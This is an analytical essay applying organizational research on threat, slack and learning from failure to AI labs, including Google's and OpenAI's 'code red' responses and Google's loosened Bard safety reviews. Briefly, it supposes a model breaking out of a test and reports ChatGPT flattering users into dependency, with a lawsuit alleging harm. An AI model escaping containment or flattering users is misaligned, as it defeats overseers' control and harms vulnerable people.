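A rival now releases a much better model, and each lab loses $500 million in annual revenue. Alder is still above its target and carries on as before. Birch takes a risk, perhaps by trying an untested way of training models. Cedar cancels its experiments and concentrates on the one product that still sells. An observer who saw only Birch and one who saw only Cedar would draw opposite conclusions about whether bad news makes labs take more risks.

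The nearest-point rule is a simplification, and March and Shapira allowed for managers who ignore it. Cedar's managers could stay focused on the $10 billion target even when the lab is close to failure. The model then predicts that they would take very large risks, because only an unlikely success could reach the target. So risk-taking usually falls near the survival point, but it may rise at a desperate lab.

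The search tradition predicts that a lab in Birch's position will try things it has avoided, but taking more risk won't necessarily benefit anyone outside the lab. Birch might try a new safety technique, or it might equally release a model after two weeks of testing instead of eight.

### How shipbuilders responded to bad years

Audia and Greve found only six earlier studies that showed any effect on risk-taking when companies performed below their aspiration level. Four suggested that these companies took more risks. The other two suggested that they took fewer, although the researchers in both had expected them to take more.

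Audia and Greve studied 11 Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995, with 178 yearly observations. They measured risk by factory expansion, because a manager who expanded at the wrong time could not easily undo it. Shipyard machinery is specialized and hard to move, demand for ships swings widely, and the companies guaranteed their workers lifetime employment. Audia and Greve expected size to matter because a large company can survive more bad years and is therefore further from its survival point.

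When return on equity fell below the company's own past standard, the smallest companies invested less in machinery and the largest invested more. The estimates imply that at 10 percentage points below the standard, the smallest company, with 538 employees, would end the year with about 7% less machinery than if it had met the standard. The largest, with about 78,000 employees, would have about 31% more. On these estimates, the effect changes direction at roughly 1,600 employees, but that figure is only a rough guide because the study had so few companies and the results for the largest ones depended on the measure. In another analysis, which used return on assets and overall factory expansion, small companies also cut back after a shortfall, but large companies showed no clear reaction.

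The difference between small and large shipbuilders remained after Audia and Greve adjusted for operating cash flow, so a lack of money to invest does not seem to explain it. They also found that expansion significantly raised the debts of small companies but not those of large ones. Managers of small yards therefore had good reason to avoid expanding in a bad year, which makes it hard to tell whether fear narrowed their thinking or they calculated correctly. The study left out 12 other builders for lack of accounting data, including two that failed during the period. Companies that close to failure would have been especially useful to examine.

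The study also found that bigger companies expanded their factories proportionally less, regardless of performance, which should worry large labs. Audia and Greve attribute this to inertia, since large companies communicate more slowly and need more approvals. Managers at large companies may be free from the fear of failure but still find it harder to act.

A shipbuilder that responds to a bad year by buying more of the same machinery takes a large risk without changing how it builds ships. Kacperczyk, Beckman and Moliterno (2015) argue that researchers should treat risk and change separately. On their account, managers change what the organization does when results reveal an organizational problem, and take risks when results threaten them personally. A lab's chief executive who fears dismissal might gamble on a product the company did not need, while one whose job is secure might reorganize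 the safety team without taking much risk.

### What more than 200 studies add up to

Researchers have since pooled the evidence on how organizations respond to results above and below their aspirations. *Organizational responses to performance feedback*, a 2021 meta-analysis of 113 studies by Kotiloglu, Chen and Lechler, began by noting that findings often conflict. *Unfinished business* (2023) combined 205 studies covering nearly 3.4 million yearly observations of companies and reported results in line with the earlier work.

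On average, companies responded more the further their performance fell below the aspiration level, which is consistent with Cyert and March. The responses included search, risk-taking, strategic change and spending on research. But the average correlation between performance and response was only −0.076, which accounts for about 0.6% of the variation between companies. Knowing how far a lab has fallen short would therefore help us very little in predicting what it will do next.

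*Unfinished business* also reports a weaker response to poor results in studies that included chief executives' experience in the job among their variables than in studies that did not (−0.059 against −0.110), and a stronger response in studies that included their education or specialist training (−0.166 against −0.078). The first comparison does not really test whether long-serving executives respond less, because a study that records how long each executive has served can include both new and long-serving ones. The idea is still plausible, since long-serving executives may trust methods that worked for them before.

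*Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship* (Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, 2018) found, across 154 studies, relatively stronger evidence that performance feedback leads organizations to search than that it leads them to change. Commissioning a review is easier than acting on it. After an AI incident, a lab may honestly look for the cause, consult outsiders and consider many options, and then go back to what it was doing. Such a lab would pass the first test of adaptation, whether the institution gathered more kinds of information, but fail the later ones.

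A later version of the same analysis, *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback*, covered 156 studies and found average effects ranging from negative (−0.106) to positive (0.055). The effect varied with the organization's age, ownership and the turbulence of its surroundings, as well as with the kind of goal and the standard of comparison. Labs differ on nearly all of these. A young private company that answers to a few investors and an old public one with other businesses could respond in opposite ways to the same release by a rival.

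### Fear of losing money and fear of losing control

March and Shapira explain the conflicting findings by how close an organization is to failure. Another possible explanation is what managers think they are about to lose. In *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001) separated the threatened loss of control, which matters in the threat-rigidity hypothesis, from the threatened loss of resources, which matters in prospect theory. Threats had the effects that the two literatures predicted, but opportunities did not.

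George and colleagues drew on this distinction when they proposed that managers break with convention when they fear losing resources and conform when they fear losing control. They predicted the reverse for opportunities: a chance to gain resources makes managers conventional, and a chance to gain control makes them inventive. The predictions about threats therefore had some prior support, but an earlier result counted against those about opportunities.

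The theory is most interesting for AI when managers cannot tell which loss they face and so split their response. They take substantive action on the threat from the more powerful party and respond symbolically to the other.

After a serious incident, a lab's investors might withdraw money, and a regulator might restrict what it can release. If managers think the investors are more powerful, the theory predicts that they will make a real and unconventional change to the business but conform only symbolically for the regulator, for example by adopting a safety policy that resembles everyone else's. If they think the regulator is more powerful, it predicts that they will adopt standard safety practices in earnest and offer investors a novel plan they do not intend to carry out. There is a precedent in companies whose boards announced plans to buy back shares. Chief executives who opposed the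 plans did not carry them out, and the gap between announcement and practice was wider when they had more power over the board. Researchers could test the prediction by comparing what a lab announced with what its staff and computers were doing six months later.

George and colleagues' way of combining the theories has a weakness. They define the cautious response as doing what other respected organizations do, whereas threat rigidity concerns an organization's own habits. A lab that drops its usual method to copy a rival would count as cautious in their framework, even though it has changed a great deal by its own standards. After a capability surprise, when several labs may be copying the same competitor, a response will often be cautious by one definition but not by the other.

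The theory also suggests another way to read the study of 34 US agencies, in which agencies became more rigid when their reputations declined or fluctuated. A hostile Congress threatens an agency's freedom to act at least as much as its budget, whereas a company that misses a sales target has usually lost money but kept its freedom. Some of the disagreement between the two traditions may therefore come from differences in the organizations studied.

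### How much slack is enough

Slack means money, staff, computing power or time beyond what current operations need. March and Shapira's model suggests that slack matters partly because reserves move the survival point further away. Suppose investors give Cedar enough money to stay in business on revenue of only $1 billion a year. Its revenue is still $6 billion, but that is now $5 billion above the survival point and $4 billion below the target, so under the nearest-point rule its managers will turn their attention back to the target. They should then start taking risks, even though the lab's product has not improved.

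Slack also provides the people and time that a search needs. Greve notes that organizations typically run at high workloads, so a search can cause long delays in regular work and in the search itself. A manager who wants three engineers to spend a month on an idea that may fail needs three whose regular work can wait. But an organization with ample slack can also absorb its mistakes for years without examining them. If a lab can pay compensation, replace a lost customer and cover a disappointing quarter out of reserves, the shortfall that would have started a search may never become visible.

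Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati tested the balance between these effects in *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996), using 264 departments of two multinational corporations. To measure slack, they asked managers to imagine that a sudden development took 10% of everyone's time away from the department's work, and to estimate how seriously its output would suffer over the following year. They asked a similar question about a 10% budget cut. A department whose output would hardly suffer had plenty of slack.

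The relationship between slack and innovation was an inverted U. Departments with very little slack innovated less because they lacked the resources to experiment. Innovation also fell in departments with a great deal of slack, which Nohria and Gulati attribute to weaker discipline, as managers with ample resources keep weak projects going. The result is plausible, but it rests on managers' reports about their own departments, and a manager who is proud of the department might exaggerate both its innovations and its ability to cope. The best amount of slack for an AI lab also can't be read from this curve, since the peak presumably depends on the work.

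Everyday innovation also differs from responding to a shock. Alan Meyer's *Adapting to Environmental Jolts* (1982) comes closer to examining a shock response. Meyer was already studying 19 hospitals in the San Francisco area when doctors went on strike in 1975 over the cost of malpractice insurance. Operations stopped and beds emptied. The earlier research let Meyer compare each hospital's strategy, structure, ideology and slack before the strike with what it did during and after.

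The hospitals responded in very different ways. Slack partly explained the differences, but ideology and strategy predicted the responses better than slack or structure did. Meyer used "ideology" to mean the staff's shared beliefs about what kind of hospital they worked in and what the strike meant. With only 19 hospitals, the ranking of these influences cannot be very precise. Still, it suggests that a rich lab may not adapt just because it has the resources to do so. Staff who believe the lab exists to be first will probably use spare resources to move faster.

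Meyer also found that hospitals used the strike to introduce unrelated changes. Executives who have wanted to merge two departments for years may likewise use the week after an AI incident to do it. Researchers counting the changes a lab makes after a shock would need to find out which ones managers had already planned.

### What labs can spare

Labs are difficult to place on Nohria and Gulati's curve because a lab can have a lot of one kind of slack and little of another. OpenAI is the clearest example. The Next Web reported that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026). These figures imply costs of about $21 billion in three months.

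Whether that counts as a shortfall depends on the goal. OpenAI's revenue was a great success compared with its own past, but the quarter fell far short of breaking even, which need not have surprised investors who had agreed to pay for rapid growth. The aspiration formula doesn't determine which of these goals managers watch. The survival point is equally hard to locate, because a company that spends twice what it earns can continue for as long as others are willing to finance it. A serious incident could frighten those backers and move the survival point overnight without changing the quarter's revenue.

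A lab with a large bank balance has no slack if it has already promised that cash to the companies that build its data centers. Money also takes time to turn into other resources. A lab can approve a budget for ten more security researchers in an afternoon, but it may take months to hire them and longer before they understand its systems.

Computing power is a particular problem after an incident because researchers may need to rerun a model many times, under slightly different conditions, to find out why it broke out of a test. These runs would use the same chips that serve customers and train the next model, so every week of investigation visibly takes computing time from another team. A lab with enough money to take large risks might therefore still lack the spare computing power to learn from them.

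Staff time seems to be just as tight. When OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face breach, it said this would slow its research, which suggests that the people and systems involved had no idle capacity. Nohria and Gulati's question would be easy to ask any lab's safety team. If an incident took 10% of the team's time for a year, which evaluations would it drop? A team has some slack if it can name several it would not mind losing. If it would have to delay a release, it probably has very little, and its managers will feel pressure to end the investigation early.

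### What regulators can spare

Government bodies that work on advanced AI began with far less money. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the following year. OpenAI, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, takes in $10 million in a little over two hours. In 2023 the British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. In May 2024 the European Commission planned more than 140 staff for its AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

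These sums date from the bodies' first years, so they are a poor guide to what each could spend in 2026. They also measure total resources, including those already committed. An office whose 140 people are all busy with legally required duties has no slack, and would have to neglect some of those duties to study a model that appeared without warning. Officials may also have a reason to spend the reserve they would need in a shock, because a legislature may see unspent money as a sign that the agency needs less.

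An agency cannot go bankrupt as a lab can, but politicians can abolish it, cut its budget or change its purpose. If March and Shapira's model applies to public bodies, officials who think this might happen are likely to focus more on survival than on any safety target, and to avoid untried methods that could embarrass them. The small shipbuilders became cautious after bad years, which offers some indirect support. But an agency's performance is much harder to measure than a return on equity, so officials may not know how close they are to the survival point.

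A larger budget lets an agency hire testers and buy computing time, but officials can more safely try a method that may fail when funding is guaranteed for several years. If a government doubled an agency's budget for only one year, staff might stay as cautious as before, because they would still have to defend every experiment in the next budget.

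## Why money moves before routines, from newspapers to Google after ChatGPT

A larger budget changes an organization only if people also change how they use it. Clark Gilbert, then at Harvard Business School, distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to change where money, staff and attention go, from routine rigidity, a failure to change the processes that use them. In *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), he found that a strong sense of threat reduced resource rigidity and increased routine rigidity in the same organizations. This may explain part of the dispute between threat rigidity and the search tradition. A researcher who measures spending will see a threatened company act boldly, while one who studies how it makes decisions may see it become more rigid.

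### Eight newspapers and the internet

Gilbert studied eight newspapers owned by four companies as readers and advertisers were starting to move online. He drew on 62 interviews, internal documents and his own observation, which let him compare what managers said about the internet with what they spent on it and how they ran their websites.

The newspapers understandably spent little on the web at first. Companies tend to invest in what their current customers want, and people who bought or advertised in a printed newspaper were not asking for a website. An established company also gains less than a newcomer from a new product that takes sales from its existing ones. A reader who switches from print to the web is a new customer for a start-up, but may be worth less to the newspaper than before.

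That calculation changed once managers saw the internet as a threat. They now expected to lose those readers and advertisers anyway, so keeping a reader online was better than losing one entirely. Spending on online ventures rose by as much as 400%, to five times its earlier level.

But managers also controlled the ventures more tightly. Senior people took over decisions about the web, and managers experimented less because they committed early to one plan. Staff fell back on print habits, copying articles onto the screen and treating the website as another edition of the newspaper.

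The extra money helps explain the tighter control. A manager who has just persuaded a board to multiply a budget by five needs to show it a plan, and can't easily say that the team will try several things and see what happens. Suppose an AI lab triples its spending on safety tests after a rival's release. Executives ask for weekly figures, so the team runs more of the tests it already knows how to count. An outsider who looked only at the budget would overestimate how much the lab had changed.

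### How some newspapers loosened their routines

Some of the newspapers escaped this pattern. At these papers, people from outside the industry influenced how managers set up the online venture and favored separating it from the print operation. Staff in a separate venture could treat the internet as an opportunity and try things that didn't belong in a newspaper.

The parent company still saw a threat, and Gilbert thought this was useful because fear kept it funding the new venture. His advice is that senior managers should be worried enough to pay for the venture, while the people running it need enough distance from that worry to experiment.

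Eight cases can't establish how often this works. Newspapers with the same owner shared budgets and executives, so for some purposes Gilbert had closer to four cases. He also developed his explanation from the same newspapers he used to illustrate it. Companies that listened to outsiders may have been more flexible to begin with, so separation may not have caused the difference. Flexible routines also don't guarantee a successful business, and American newspapers lost most of their advertising revenue over the following fifteen years.

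The study is still a good source of predictions about AI because it gives researchers two things to track separately, money and routines. Google's response to ChatGPT is a suitable test because the company had plenty of money and journalists obtained an unusual amount of evidence about its routines.

### Google's code red

Google already had the relevant technology in November 2022. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and it had a conversational model called LaMDA. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a later interview in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later anyway. He thought people would not have accepted such a flawed product from Google. If so, much of the surprise was how readily the public accepted a chatbot that made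 mistakes.

Google shifted attention and staff within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The New York Times reported in December 2022, citing a memo and an audio recording, that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups to deal with ChatGPT. Managers reassigned people from research, trust and safety, and other departments to build AI prototypes and products. Some of the people doing this work therefore came from teams whose work included preventing harm.

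Pichai also turned to Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Tabahriti, in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*, cites the Times's report that the two, who had given up their daily roles more than three years earlier, had met executives to discuss AI strategy. *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search* (ETCentric, 2023) put the search business they were helping to defend at $149 billion a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, found them still involved three years later, so their help was more than a brief emergency measure.

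The best evidence on routines is an internal Google presentation that the Times reviewed in January 2023. It described a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check that technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products sooner. Google also planned to let teams developing AI conduct their own reviews. It would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted in a release, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly said obviously meant accepting more.

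Pichai announced the chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he called it an "experimental" service, and it ran on LaMDA.

### The dispute over Bard's risk assessment

What happened inside the review teams is harder to establish, because much of the evidence comes from unnamed sources. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, republished by Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former workers and reviewed internal documents.

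Screenshots show that one employee who tried Bard before its release called it "a pathological liar", and another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In February an employee posted a note that read "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

Bloomberg also reported that, at a meeting in December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, discussed the scores Google used to judge whether a product was ready. Child safety still had to reach 100%, but she suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough to launch for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. Lowering a threshold clearly changes a routine, and Google could do so much faster than it could build a better model.

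People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in March Gennai overruled an assessment by members of her team that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023) relays a more serious account from The New York Times, whose sources said that two reviewers had recommended blocking the release and that Gennai altered their document to remove the recommendation and play down the risks.

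Gennai disputed this. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch. She also said reviewers were not supposed to recommend whether to proceed. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether she softened the assessment. But even on her version, the people who had examined Bard's risks had no say in the final decision.

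Google's problems with ethical review predate ChatGPT. The company pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, in December 2020 and February 2021. Two employees told Bloomberg that reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary. If a company's checks were already weak, a shock may wrongly appear to have weakened them, so the Green Lane presentation is better evidence of a change than the low morale that ethics staff described.

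Some employees thought Google had checked its new products enough and that Bard was safer than its competitors. A Google spokesperson said responsible AI remained a top priority.

### One lab, fewer papers

In April 2023, Google merged its two main AI research groups. It had started Brain in-house, and had bought DeepMind, a London lab, in 2014 and left it considerable independence. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, ran the combined Google DeepMind. The newspapers Gilbert studied had loosened their routines by separating the new venture from the old business, whereas Google did almost the opposite. But Google had a case for merging, because two groups training rival models would have had to share computing power and duplicate much of the work.

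Google also became more reluctant to share research. Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* reproduces the opening of a May 2023 Washington Post report. Two people who knew about a February staff meeting told the Post that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had ordered researchers to hold back papers until Google had turned the work into products. Dean's department had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, and he said OpenAI had kept up by reading them.

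The limits were still tightening two years later. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times report in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), researchers had to wait six months to publish some papers and needed several approvals.

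A company can reasonably protect a discovery that a rival would copy, but the reports of suppressed bad news are more troubling. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays researchers' claims that DeepMind held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The latter is difficult to explain as protecting trade secrets. These accounts come from scientists whose papers the rules affected, and no published internal policy document supports them.

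### Google on the four tests

Google's results on the four tests of adaptation were mixed. The code red improved information by giving engineers easier access to Google's most advanced models. A former employee told Bloomberg that engineers had previously struggled to get this access and often started by experimenting with other companies' models instead. Google also learned a lot about Bard's faults by asking staff to try it. But it became harder for complaints to influence decisions. Ethics employees said speaking up had become futile, and several objected to new rules for internal mailing lists, which Google presented as a way to reduce toxicity. Bloomberg also reported that teams working on AI features were cut off from one another. Senior managers were probably not short of warnings, since 7,000 people read a note containing one.

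Control over strategy moved up to Pichai and a small group of leaders, as threat rigidity predicts. The plan to let development teams review their own products moved some authority down, but to the people with the most to gain from a quick approval. Control of research did not later move back either. In August 2026, Hassabis gave up the chief executive title to become chairman of DeepMind. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, writes that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations without that title and reported directly to Pichai. Engineers saw power shifting from London to Google's California headquarters. Google disputed that and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

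Google differs most from Gilbert's newspapers on the test of whether a response was new. Its products fit his account well, since it built Bard on a model it already had and added AI features to existing products such as Docs and YouTube, much as newspapers had put print articles online. But Google had habitually been cautious with chatbots, and it dropped that habit within months. Its routines for building products seem to have persisted while its routines for approving them changed quickly. Perhaps approval rules are easier to change than ways of working, because managers can loosen a rule by lowering a threshold.

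Google's dominant response may be reorganization. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that when something at Google performs badly, "their solution is to just do a huge reorg", along with shifting computing power and priorities. If so, the 2023 merger and the 2026 reshuffle were two instances of the same response.

Google does worst on recurrence. After it introduced the first Gemini model in December 2023, it faced a backlash over inaccurate and ahistorical images, and its AI search summaries included advice to eat glue and rocks. In spring 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report (Fortune, 2025), although it published a short one later. These were different products with different faults, and a company that releases more will make more visible mistakes. Still, the incidents suggest that Google sustained its faster pace of release better than any improvement in catching problems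 beforehand.

### Whether Google learned or could afford to wait

Google's commercial recovery is the main evidence against a gloomy reading, because a company frozen by threat should not have been able to recover this way. Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users by October 2025. The next month, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, Google released Gemini 3 and put it into products with billions of users the same day. The model did so well that OpenAI declared an emergency of its own.

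Some of that success came from technical learning, without which more money would not have been enough. In *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, Kahn (2025) notes that Google's researchers credited part of Gemini 3's improvement to pretraining, the initial stage of building a model. Some specialists had thought labs had largely exhausted the gains from pretraining.

Nine months later, Google was struggling again. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates, and three DeepMind engineers blamed the company's failure to make coding a priority. One of them said that in summer 2025 Google had been preoccupied with protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Meanwhile, rivals were building coding tools, which became the basis for assistants that could organize files or draft documents for ordinary users. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve at coding and said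 its teams were working on it.

This second lapse looks like single-loop learning. Google had become much better at building chatbots, but it seems to have kept assuming that the competition was about search and chat. But the engineers were speaking after things had gone wrong, when a missed opportunity is easier to see.

Google's position then changed again. Artificial Analysis (October 2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, ranked Google's new model first on its index of overall performance on October 28, though only selected users had access. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, ranked Google's November model third overall. As a coding agent, Neon performed about as well as Anthropic's best public models at roughly half the cost per task. The weakness engineers had complained about in August had largely disappeared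 by November.

Most of the important technical decisions probably came before the August reshuffle. Google had said it was already training Gemini 4 at that point, and Carbon took first place only twelve weeks after Hassabis's announcement.

Google had time to make these corrections because it had slack. Search kept earning money through the failures, and the company had its own chips and cloud business. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do very well without leading. A start-up might not have survived long enough to release Gemini 4 if it had launched Bard, spent three years catching up and then missed the rise of coding tools.

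Both slack and learning probably helped Google recover, with slack mattering more the first time. Google took three years to overtake its rivals after ChatGPT and only months to recover from the coding lapse, as we would expect if it had become better at learning. But it started much further behind in 2022, so the comparison is weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence if Google noticed the next change in what customers want before a rival's product made it obvious. Slack helps much less with noticing such changes, and may even hinder it by making a late start survivable.

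### Meta's separate unit and Anthropic's late release

Meta responded to ChatGPT by gathering its generative AI staff into one product group in early 2023. Two years later, it put Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, in charge of a new superintelligence effort. That is close to the newspapers' way out, which was to bring in an outsider and set up a separate venture. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) describes reports that researchers in Meta's elite AI unit then thought executives cared too much about using AI to raise short-term revenue, and that Wang clashed with one of Mark Zuckerberg's senior lieutenants. Meta said everyone was getting along. By August 2026, Hill-Smith placed a Meta model ahead of the strongest one Google had shipped. This is mild evidence that separation helps, though Meta had also spent heavily on hiring.

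Anthropic's response shows how a shock can change a cautious lab's decisions without anyone overruling a reviewer. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research rather than releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. ChatGPT had helped to narrow that gap, so Anthropic could apply the same principle before and after November 2022 and reach opposite decisions.

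### OpenAI's code red of December 2025

On December 1, 2025, two weeks after Gemini 3 appeared, Altman sent OpenAI staff a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He delayed work on advertising, AI agents (including ones for shopping), and Pulse, a daily news digest. Goldman reports that ChatGPT still had 800 million weekly users, but Platformer wrote that its usage had been flat since the summer. OpenAI had already been at "code orange" in October, when the head of ChatGPT set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

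OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo, but the code red can't have produced the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the model had been in development for many months. Selected customers had tested it for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before Altman sent the memo. Simo did say that the code red had helped with the release.

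GPT-5.2 was competitive with Gemini 3 Pro, though its lead depended on who measured it. On OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, against 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that the two models tied on an independent coding index.

OpenAI's executives described the code red as an ordinary management tool. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that leaders had used code reds before to focus staff on one goal. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, called it "a way of forcing company focus" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to*). Both had reason to sound relaxed because investors and customers were listening. But if they were right, the code red was itself a dominant response,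 and its novelty to outsiders is weak evidence of adaptation.

People know a practised emergency is supposed to end, which is an advantage. Lightcap said within the first two weeks that OpenAI would come out of its emergency. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reported that the company hoped to do so in January, after Gemini 3 had done less damage than Altman feared. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would begin testing advertisements in ChatGPT, so the pause on advertising, its most commercially important side project, was brief.

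Compared with Google's code red, OpenAI's mainly moved resources. Simo said OpenAI used it to tell staff which area should get more people and computing power and which work could wait. No report described anything like the Green Lane or a lower threshold for fairness. Simo said GPT-5.2 was safer than earlier models on nearly every measure, including self-harm and emotional reliance. The day OpenAI released the model, the estate of a woman killed by her son sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to her death.

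Platformer described a slower change at OpenAI that began before the alarm. Earlier in 2025, the company had made ChatGPT less flattering after some users developed delusions or became dependent on it, and people then used it less. OpenAI spent much of the rest of the year trying to regain that engagement without causing the same harm. An order to focus on ChatGPT could serve either aim, depending on whether managers judged the surge by how often users returned or by how those users were doing.

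## What organizations learn from accidents and near misses, and how they forget

A company can see from its sales figures that it has fallen behind a rival, but when its product injures someone, it first has to work out what happened. To learn from an accident, an organization has to notice it, find its causes, change a routine, and keep the change going after the people involved have moved to other jobs.

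### Where learning breaks down

People who could learn from an event often never hear about it. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes Amy Edmondson's interviews with executives, who typically thought that 2% to 5% of failures in their organizations deserved blame but admitted treating 70% to 90% as blameworthy. As a result, Edmondson wrote, many failures go unreported.

When investigators look for causes, they often stop at the person closest to the accident. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, point out that once an airline has fired or transferred a pilot, managers tend to assume the problem is solved. Organizations may also fail to act on a sound recommendation. British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995, but investigators of the 2000 Air France Concorde crash found that Air France had never made them.

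### Airlines and varied causes

Haunschild and Sullivan studied whether airlines learn more when their mishaps have different causes. They examined 1,346 accidents and serious incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997. Accidents involved death, serious injury or substantial aircraft damage, while incidents were lesser events that affected or could have affected safety.

Two readers sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance error. The researchers then scored the variety of causes with an entropy formula:

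variety = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of causes that fall into category i. An accident with a single cause scores 0. One with two mechanical faults and a pilot's mistake scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot's mistake and a maintenance error scores 1.10. Each airline received one score for the variety of causes within its individual events and another for the variety across all of them. Both scores covered the previous three years and gave recent years more weight.

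The airlines averaged 4.07 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in variety across events lowered an airline's later rate by about 1.66, and an increase of one standard deviation in variety within events lowered it by 0.88. These estimates control for the airline's size, age and profitability, the severity and number of its recent events, and the whole industry's experience. Airlines learned much less from having more events. One more recent event lowered the later rate by only about 0.04, and this effect was no longer clear once the analysis included variety across events.

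One airline executive gave the researchers an example of how varied accidents might help an airline learn. The airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, a maintenance crew forgot to put the covers back on the engines, which then lost their oil. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline realized that everyone involved had been hurrying because managers prized on-time departures. If both accidents had involved ice, the airline might have retrained its pilots and looked no further. Similarly, a data leak and a badly tested model at an AI lab could both come from pressure to release quickly, and separate investigations might miss that shared cause.

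Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes later had fewer errors by pilots, flight attendants, ground crew and maintenance staff, but no fewer equipment faults. Haunschild and Sullivan think these airlines had stopped simply blaming the pilot, though they accept that the pilots, rather than the airlines, may have learned. Repetition helped only in the simplest cases, where an airline had often had one type of single-cause event and later had fewer of that type.

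The main weakness is that the variety of causes and the number of events are strongly correlated (0.82), which makes their effects hard to separate. An airline with an exceptionally bad year will record many different causes and will probably do better afterward even if it learns nothing. Adjusting for the number of recent events reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Variety also did not help the large major carriers, which ran the most mixed fleets. Airlines with mixed fleets improved as the industry gained experience, perhaps because they had departments to study industry data or because regulators pressed them harder. A lab with many products may likewise learn more from other labs' incidents than from its own, if those labs disclose them.

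### Rockets and a statistical trap

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) studied whether organizations that launch rockets into orbit learn more from failure or success. They used an organization's earlier successes and failures to predict whether a launch would fail. Failures improved later performance more than successes did, and knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly.

Organizations plausibly learn more from failure than from success, since people investigate failures much more thoroughly than successes. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* notes that within months of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators had gone through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews. But University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) points out that rocket failures are hard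 to conceal, so launch organizations seldom fail to notice them. Other organizations may learn less from failures that are easier to hide.

The statistics are less secure than the reasoning. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the rocket study among several that count all of an organization's past successes and failures, and demonstrates that this method can show learning where there is none. Between one failure and the next, the number of past failures stays the same while successes accumulate, so the next failure always comes when the count of successes is at its highest for that stretch. The method therefore makes successes appear to raise the chance of failure and, to balance this, past failures appear to lower it, even if every launch is a coin toss.

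The paper used records of 41,704 American liver transplants to demonstrate the problem. The researchers assigned deaths to patients at random, so no hospital could have learned anything, yet the standard method still showed strong learning from failure. The effect was about twice as large as the estimate from the real data.

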